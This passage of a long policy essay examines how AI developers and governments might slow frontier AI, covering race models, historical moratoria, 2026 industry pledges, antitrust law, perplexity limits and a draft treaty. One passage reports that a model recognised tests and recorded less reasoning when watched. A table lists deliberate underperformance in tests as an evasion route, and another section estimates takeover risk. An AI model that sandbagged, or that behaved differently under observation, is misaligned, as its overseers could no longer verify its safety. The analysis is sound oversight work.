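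Tan also expects the effect of inspections to depend on how close the two sides are to AGI. Inspections would calm the race while both sides were far away, since each could see that it had time. Near the end, they could set off a sprint by showing the slower side that it was about to lose.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues come to a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose between racing and pausing. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, and the uncertainty about who can build one. The model assumes that a superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if a racing country builds it, and no chance if a country that paused builds it.

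Suppose two countries are level in the race, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low. A country will keep a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It will pause while the other races only if it thinks the catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, both a joint pause and a race are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

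If one country is well ahead, it may pause alone. In one example, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower does best to race. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%, because the country that paused still usually wins.

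Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan mostly because of two assumptions. They include joint restraint among the possible outcomes, and they let a country's choice change the risk. In their model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is. A country that races makes a careless winner more likely, so racing carries a higher risk of catastrophe than holding back. In Tan's basic model, the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, so a country can't make itself safer by holding back.

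In this model, a country that "pauses" slows down to take every precaution, and it can still win the race safely. The results therefore support careful pacing by a strong leader better than they support a complete halt, because a leader that stopped completely couldn't win 62% of the time against a rival that carried on.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more attractive to them, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence is thin, because a country can set up an institute and still value winning more than it fears a catastrophe. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it's a reason to be careful with their reading of the political trend.

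Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would let a country dominate the rest. It might need a large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing its models or attacking its data centres. If they are right, the payoff for racing alone should be lower than the 4 in their table. Lowering it would encourage joint restraint more than the change they make to the payoff for a mutual race. They also think a country's own restraint can make its rival less likely to race, but their table leaves out this effect because it treats the choices as independent.

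### What the models leave out

The recent models have only two players. The real race involves at least three strong American developers and several Chinese ones, and a pause that suits two of them could fail because of a third. Interests also conflict within each country. A government facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the long-term interest these models assume it has, and its companies may lobby against a pause that would benefit the country.

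These models oversimplify safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so moving researchers to safety work during a pause wouldn't help. In Gan's model it would, but he assumes that researchers keep learning at a steady rate for years while the AI systems they study stay the same. If the serious problems appear only in more capable systems, his figures for pauses of two or three years are too optimistic.

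The models also leave out displacement. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing at a fixed rate even during a long pause. If companies ordered fewer chips during the pause, a developer that broke it would take longer to catch up.

Inspectors in Gan's model never make mistakes, but real inspectors could raise a false alarm and restart a race between two countries that had both kept their word. Inspections could also reveal secrets that help a rival or weaken a country's defences, and Gan counts only the resources that inspections use.

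In these models, the players also know how dangerous the race is, and usually agree about it. They can't learn anything about the danger from a pause, so the models can't show whether a developer that paused alone would warn others.

When racing and restraint are both stable, the models don't predict which will happen or how players who are already racing could switch to restraint. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains stable even when both countries would gain from an agreement and could enforce it.

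## Can competing developers slow down together?

Rival scientists have agreed to stop at least once before. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a committee he chaired published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium.

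The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on rules for starting again. Riskier experiments would need stricter precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

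The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 didn't bring about a pause. It called for labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and for governments to step in if the labs didn't act quickly. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI, the leading developer, didn't agree to a pause, though a short one might have done it little harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

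The biologists who called for a halt were giving up their own experiments, while most people who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop. Berg's committee also asked for much less. It named two kinds of experiment and proposed a meeting to decide what to do next, while the AI letter covered the main product of an entire industry. The biologists' main funder could make researchers follow the rules, but no funder or regulator had that power over AI companies.

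Commercial pressure was weaker in 1974 too, since Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, wasn't founded until 1976. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Asilomar is therefore a better model for a joint halt to a few named practices, such as letting an AI model train its successor unsupervised, than for a halt to all AI development.

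### Who has agreed to what in 2026

This year, some of the people who would have to slow down have called for restraint. Over the summer, employees of American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 people signed, with every US frontier company represented, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. The signatories wanted governments to have these tools before anyone had to decide whether to use them, but didn't promise to slow down themselves.

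Amodei's September plan had three steps. Developers would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis's support didn't commit Google to anything, and Google kept releasing new models through the autumn. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported.

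Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have begun to talk about a slower pace, and that Altman told staff the company was open to one. In public he adds that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and no joint pause has followed.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. It relies on the companies to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz took it as permission for developers to meet and agree on safety standards, and as a call for them to finish bringing in embedded evaluators. None of the reported terms limits how capable a model may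 be or how fast a company may develop one.

| Initiative | Who joined | What it binds them to | Who stands apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Over 1,300 employees, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing | Their employers, none of which promised to slow down |
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic and OpenAI on evaluators; the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind in words | Access for evaluators | Meta and the US President |
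| Joint pause | Nobody, though OpenAI is reportedly open to a slower pace | Nothing | Every developer, so far |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the US President | Safety standards and audits, without legal force | Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers |

Trump signed the Accord but refuses to slow down. He answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. He can also veto any law that would require developers to slow down. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

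Wiblin expects more agreement on security, because neither party wants China to steal companies' model weights. Congress could require companies to protect their weights before they train more powerful models. Such a law would halt training until a company met that condition, even if its supporters never called it pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

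### Evaluators inside the companies

Of the measures in these plans, embedded evaluators have progressed the furthest. Amodei models them on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says he wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic now works with METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's testing centre, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

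Mowshowitz thinks the access still falls short of an employee's because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He also finds the arrangement expensive and annoying. METR's report on Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure how fast a developer is moving. But Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence, so competitors deciding whether to hold back would have had to take the conclusions on trust. Evaluators could instead report only a few agreed facts, such as how many chips a company uses for research, and keep the methods secret.

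Without someone inside each company, developers would have to rely on each other's documents. Mowshowitz worries that xAI or Meta could easily write a risk report that met the legal requirements without revealing much, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same if they chose. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, but treats its separate responsible scaling policy as the real one.

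### What competition law allows

An agreement between competitors to slow down closely resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether they had benefits. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A company that decides on its own to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, does not violate this ban on agreements.

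Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court replied that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. In a 1969 case closer to AI, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to make such agreements. AI developers who jointly held back capabilities would also be agreeing not to compete in research, although they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public.

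A developer takes on some legal risk even by saying when it would pause. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive said on an earnings call on what terms the company would stop undercutting its only rival. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did is similar in form. A government case against such a statement would be strange, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility.

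Developers can still work together to publish safety research, lobby for laws and write technical standards, which courts usually judge by weighing benefits against harms. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman wrote in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting to reassure the public, and said he liked the idea of independent auditors. Amodei thinks some of the coordination that would help most with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Both can be right, because a shared test for dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend in court than a joint promise not to train a better model.

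The Accord probably doesn't protect such a promise. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had worked together to keep petrol prices up, and held that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity. For firm protection, developers would need Congress to pass an exemption stating which agreements it covers. It could cover agreements to limit training or share safety data, but not agreements to fix prices or wages or to divide customers. It could expire after a few years unless renewed.

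The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Trump's first administration used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Trump could try to use it for AI, but he opposes slowing down. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law hasn't made an agreement with its competitors.

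### The advantage of staying out

Even if the law allowed competing developers to slow down together, no company would have to join. A slowdown that prevents a catastrophe benefits everyone, including a company that kept going and took customers from those that slowed down.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). It promised to acknowledge the change publicly, and to make it only if overall risk didn't meaningfully increase. The clause limits how much a careless competitor can gain, but it also means that one careless release can lower the standard at two companies. If other developers have a similar clause, the standard could fall everywhere.

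Cooperation can be stable if members can detect and punish cheating, but a company that never joined has no promise to break. The members could agree to end the slowdown once an outsider comes within, say, two months of the most advanced member. That would limit what each could lose by joining, but it would also let a single capable outsider end the slowdown. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone might last only until Google came that close.

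### Perplexity as a shared measure

To agree on a limit, developers need a way to tell how close each of them is to it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

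log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that it was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. At around 0.76, its models began consistently solving long-standing open mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Assuming natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty has fallen from the equivalent of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Pachocki expects more new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, Exame reports. He isn't proposing that range as the limit.

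A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before it gives the model tools or sets it to work on research. Perplexity also reflects progress from better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. But it could be misleading in several ways.

Perplexity leaves out almost everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason step by step and to work as agents. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.

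Scores from different companies aren't comparable either. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first model's score is 0.8, the second's is 1.0, a difference about as large as the one between OpenAI's recent models and GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. It's harder to correct for differences in training data. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, so a company that trained on less code could get a worse score and appear further from the limit than it was.

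No model can predict everything, so some error is unavoidable, and the lowest possible score is unknown. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would look like an improvement of about a tenth but would remove half of the avoidable error. Developers could then be much closer to an important change than they would appear from the scores. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this problem and the difficulty of comparing companies. He thinks developers can find measures that work across companies, and he wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

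Diario TI reports that Amodei has welcomed the proposal as a step towards a common measure. But other developers haven't published comparable scores. An outside body could keep a secret collection of new text and code and test each developer's models on it before and after reinforcement learning. Developers would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

### What the proposed rules would stop

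Amodei's waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. A company could still sell a new model immediately. The AI Futures Project expects the waiting period to delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

Amodei also wants an agency to block training or deployment when a model crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He hasn't proposed any values for the thresholds.

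Besides proof of safeguards at each new tier of capability, OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI would test monitorability first because more capable models have become harder to monitor. By Rodriguez's account, researchers who tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. On that evidence, Astra might have failed the monitorability test that OpenAI now proposes for everyone.

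According to Diario TI, OpenAI wants companies to agree on the standards and gives government no specific role. That makes OpenAI's proposal quicker to start than Amodei's, but more vulnerable to competition-law challenges and free riders.

The AI Futures Project proposes capping the computing power companies use for AI research. In one example, a company has to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic now use about 62% of their computing power for training. If all of that counted as research and fell to 5%, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would slow to about a third of its present speed. The slowdown would probably be larger, because AI models that do research also need chips and training runs would shrink.

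As a condition of the safety share, companies must publish nearly all the code and results, so regulators don't have to tell safety research from capabilities research, which they often can't do. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the computing and then give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, in case companies find a way to misuse it.

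It has also proposed that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would work like a much longer waiting period and would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. Companies would also usually release new models to the public before using them for AI research, which reverses the present practice.

| Rule | What it would stop | What would continue | A way round it |
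|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | A much better model's work on its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Sales, safety work and research with older models | Improve models in steps too small to count |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Training or use of models with inadequate safeguards | All work below the threshold | Make a model underperform in tests |
| Evolving limits (OpenAI) | Development past a shared limit | Safety work, and gains that the measure misses | If the limit relies on perplexity, improve models after pretraining |
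| Computing caps (AI Futures Project) | Most research on more capable AI | Sales and published safety research | Record research as customer use |
| Older models only (AI Futures Project) | The newest models' help with AI research | Research by people and older models | Pass off AI research as ordinary coding |

The AI Futures Project has tried to anticipate some of the ways developers could evade a joint slowdown. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back, so the group proposes banning developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' records. Developers could still stockpile data before a cap took effect. To catch a model that deliberately does badly in tests, auditors could give it extra training on the tested tasks and see whether its score jumps.

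### Why not wait for proof of safety?

A rule based on danger seems better than a cap on computing, because it slows a company only when its models are unsafe. It also gives the company a reason to use safer methods or withdraw a model that misbehaves, while a cap slows careful and careless developers equally. The AI Futures Project admits that most of the time gained by a fixed cap comes at low capability levels, when extra time matters least. In August the project called a well-run system based on safety cases ideal. But by December Lifland was arguing against Amodei's thresholds and thought safety cases weren't the right way to pace AI development for now.

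Much of the difficulty is in estimating the risk. The group expects a 40% risk of an AI takeover under strict safety rules, which works out to roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies over 17 months. If the assessors were wrong and each company's true monthly risk was 3%, the total over the same period would be 79%. Nobody can currently tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one, and the group noted that METR's published review didn't quantify the risk.

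Companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could abuse the assessors' discretion by approving its friends' models and blocking a company it disliked. The group also worried that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. For example, an auditor who finds that a company has used 12% of its computing for research instead of 5% doesn't need to know how dangerous the research was.

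This is a convincing case for starting with caps, but not for relying on them indefinitely. A cap becomes looser as researchers learn to do more with each chip, so someone has to keep adjusting it. The AI Futures Project would adjust it based on measured capabilities, which again requires a good shared measure.

### Who watches the regulators?

Any compulsory rule gives officials power over a very valuable technology. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also fears that large companies will capture the regulators. Officials can also make mistakes. In June the White House demanded a fix for Claude Fable 5 that may have been technically impossible.

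In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reject any new regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend starting now to build up the government's ability to understand automated AI research, but aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

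Lifland replies that, given the present science of risk assessment, contested judgements about what to block are unavoidable. He sees huge problems with giving the government this power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He would also let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and let people harmed by AI sue companies even if they had followed the regulations. These two measures would still give the public some protection if the agency were captured.

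It's reasonable to doubt how hard Anthropic will fight for these safeguards. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. The draft bill that leaked in October would also have overridden some state rules.

The AI Futures Project proposes leaving officials less to decide by capping research computing. The cap would apply to every frontier company alike, so a government couldn't easily use it to punish one of them. A company could still bribe inspectors to ignore a breach, but computing records would make that easier to expose than a biased opinion about risk. Regulators could also set the cap far too high to please the industry, although the number would be public.

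## What can nonproliferation and agreements between states add?

A law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

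In the simple race described earlier, a pause can't delay dangerous AI by more than the pausing developer's lead over the nearest developer that keeps going. Governments can lengthen that lead by bringing rivals into the pause or by making it harder for them to continue. The second approach, nonproliferation, means keeping a dangerous capability, or the means to build it, from spreading. If it kept a rival 14 months behind instead of seven, the longest useful pause would double. Nonproliferation would also reduce displacement, because a halted company's staff and customers would have fewer developers to go to.

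### Chips, rented computing, weights and outputs

Chips are probably the easiest of these to control, because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on these chips, not money.

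Even so, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but there is no way to check. Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

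Strict controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign governments couldn't shut down, so controlling the equipment for chip factories is especially important. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chip-making machines more tightly than sales of chips, because chips are out of date within a few years, but a factory can supply a country for much longer.

A developer that can't buy chips can still rent them. American export rules have mainly covered chip sales, not remote use, and Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in South-East Asia. A limit on renting is in principle easier to enforce, because the owner can cut off a customer at once but can't take back a chip it has sold. But the customer may be a shell company, and a cloud company outside American control has little reason to check who its customers are.

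If a Chinese developer stole the weights of the leader's best model, it would trail the leader only in methods and chips, and a pause by the leader would achieve very little. According to RAND, companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers. We don't know how often thieves succeed, because a company may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one.

Followers can also learn from a leader by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is roughly right, Anthropic discovered much of the copying too late to prevent it. A release hold would prevent such copying more reliably than closing accounts, and would set Chinese developers back considerably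 if ChinaTalk is right about how much they learn from American models.

None of these measures can recall a model that anyone can download. Open models are four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test, so a pause at the frontier doesn't reduce the dangers of capabilities older than that. But a downloaded model doesn't come with the chips to train its successor, so open release probably undermines limits on misuse more than it undermines a halt to training. Followers can still use an open model to help train their own, and a leader that paused after publishing its best model would have given away much of its lead.

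### What happened with nuclear and biological weapons

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, so it gave up little by stopping. The United States and Britain tested all summer, and the Soviet Union started again in the autumn. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and from early November none of the three tested a weapon for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had not agreed to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

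The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. It had evidently prepared during the talks, because it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest ever. The United States needed until the following April to resume atmospheric tests. American scientists had also used the moratorium to run dozens of tiny nuclear experiments that their government didn't count as tests.

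An AI moratorium could fail in the same way if a developer stopped training but kept improving its methods and collecting chips. Cheating would also be harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear test ban, because foreign instruments can pick up a large nuclear explosion but not a training run. In June 1963 Kennedy said the United States wouldn't test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and by August the three countries had signed a treaty. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect. One side's restraint seems to have helped in 1963, when it came with a clear condition and the countries banned only what they could check.

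Biological weapons are a worse precedent for going first. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for other countries to do the same, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

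Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons probably helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, but it didn't make the Soviet Union comply. The United States could tolerate that because it still had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military use. A country that gave up advanced AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on if its rival cheated for 20 years, as the Soviet Union did.

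The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 has inspectors. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared sites while it hid a weapons programme from them, and they learned the programme's size only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections.

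Chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, and few countries can make them. But a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1970, while developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A finished model is also a file that anyone can copy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally considered a success even though four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons, but a treaty against superintelligence would fail the first time someone built one that couldn't be controlled.

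### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

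| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and only listed methods are legal |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ spent on retraining an older model | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024 and roughly a thousandth of what the largest models take today. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit. The treaty organisation could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

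A limit on computing wouldn't work for long by itself, because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. This ban is the part of the draft most likely to provoke researchers, and its authors say they aren't happy about it either. They think governments could enforce it because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

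American officials have tried to contain knowledge before, with mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite the export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption spread abroad anyway. A ban on AI research might work better, because testing a new training method at scale requires chips that governments can count.

### Counting chips and checking their use

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them at declared sites and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

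Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from ordinary use. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so linking the chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting them answer questions. If inspectors couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

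Reliable monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. Monitoring would also get harder if the danger came from what a finished model did, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model doing AI research from one writing ordinary code. That is one of the paper's main arguments for stopping soon.

They expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly reliably. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could break the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, but the same chips would need about 32 years to train a model on the scale of today's largest, at about 10²⁷ operations. The limit is therefore low enough that a cheater could exceed it by a wide margin and still be far from training a model of that size.

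The margin would shrink if secret research continued. If methods improved threefold each year for five years, the same 1,000 chips could train a model to match one of today's largest in about seven weeks. The limit on retraining is weaker still, because 16 unmonitored chips could exceed it in about ten weeks. Inspectors could miss that few chips, and a skilled team might use them to make an existing open model considerably more dangerous.

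### What happens to violators

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation wasn't good enough, an Executive Council could call for an inspection, and the country would have to grant access within 24 hours. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member countries.

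As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. A country that attacked would have to explain why publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its AI chips and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them.

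The treaty's weakness is its Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council must agree unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it. Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own intelligence to catch each other breaking the rules. The threat of force is also much less believable against a nuclear power than against a small country, since bombing a Chinese data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

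### Plans for talks that succeed or fail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a less restrictive plan, called Plan A, in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan but doesn't speak for the group, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to sites that both sides audit. The monitoring technology might need another year or two of development.

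Companies would continue to train more capable models, but only up to a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using it to work on alignment. The models would stay in guarded data centres with outgoing connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades.

Lifland would accept either Plan A or the draft treaty, which he calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race no matter what the United States offered, he would turn to Plan B.

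| | Plan S | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | Yes, to halt | Yes, to slow down | No |
| Development | Stops well below today's frontier | Continues under a rising ceiling | As slow as the United States can go without losing to China |
| Who solves alignment | People, with existing AI | Mostly AI as capable as top human experts | People and AI, in whatever time there is |
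| Main danger | The ban breaks down over the decades | People can't control the AI they rely on | The race speeds up again |

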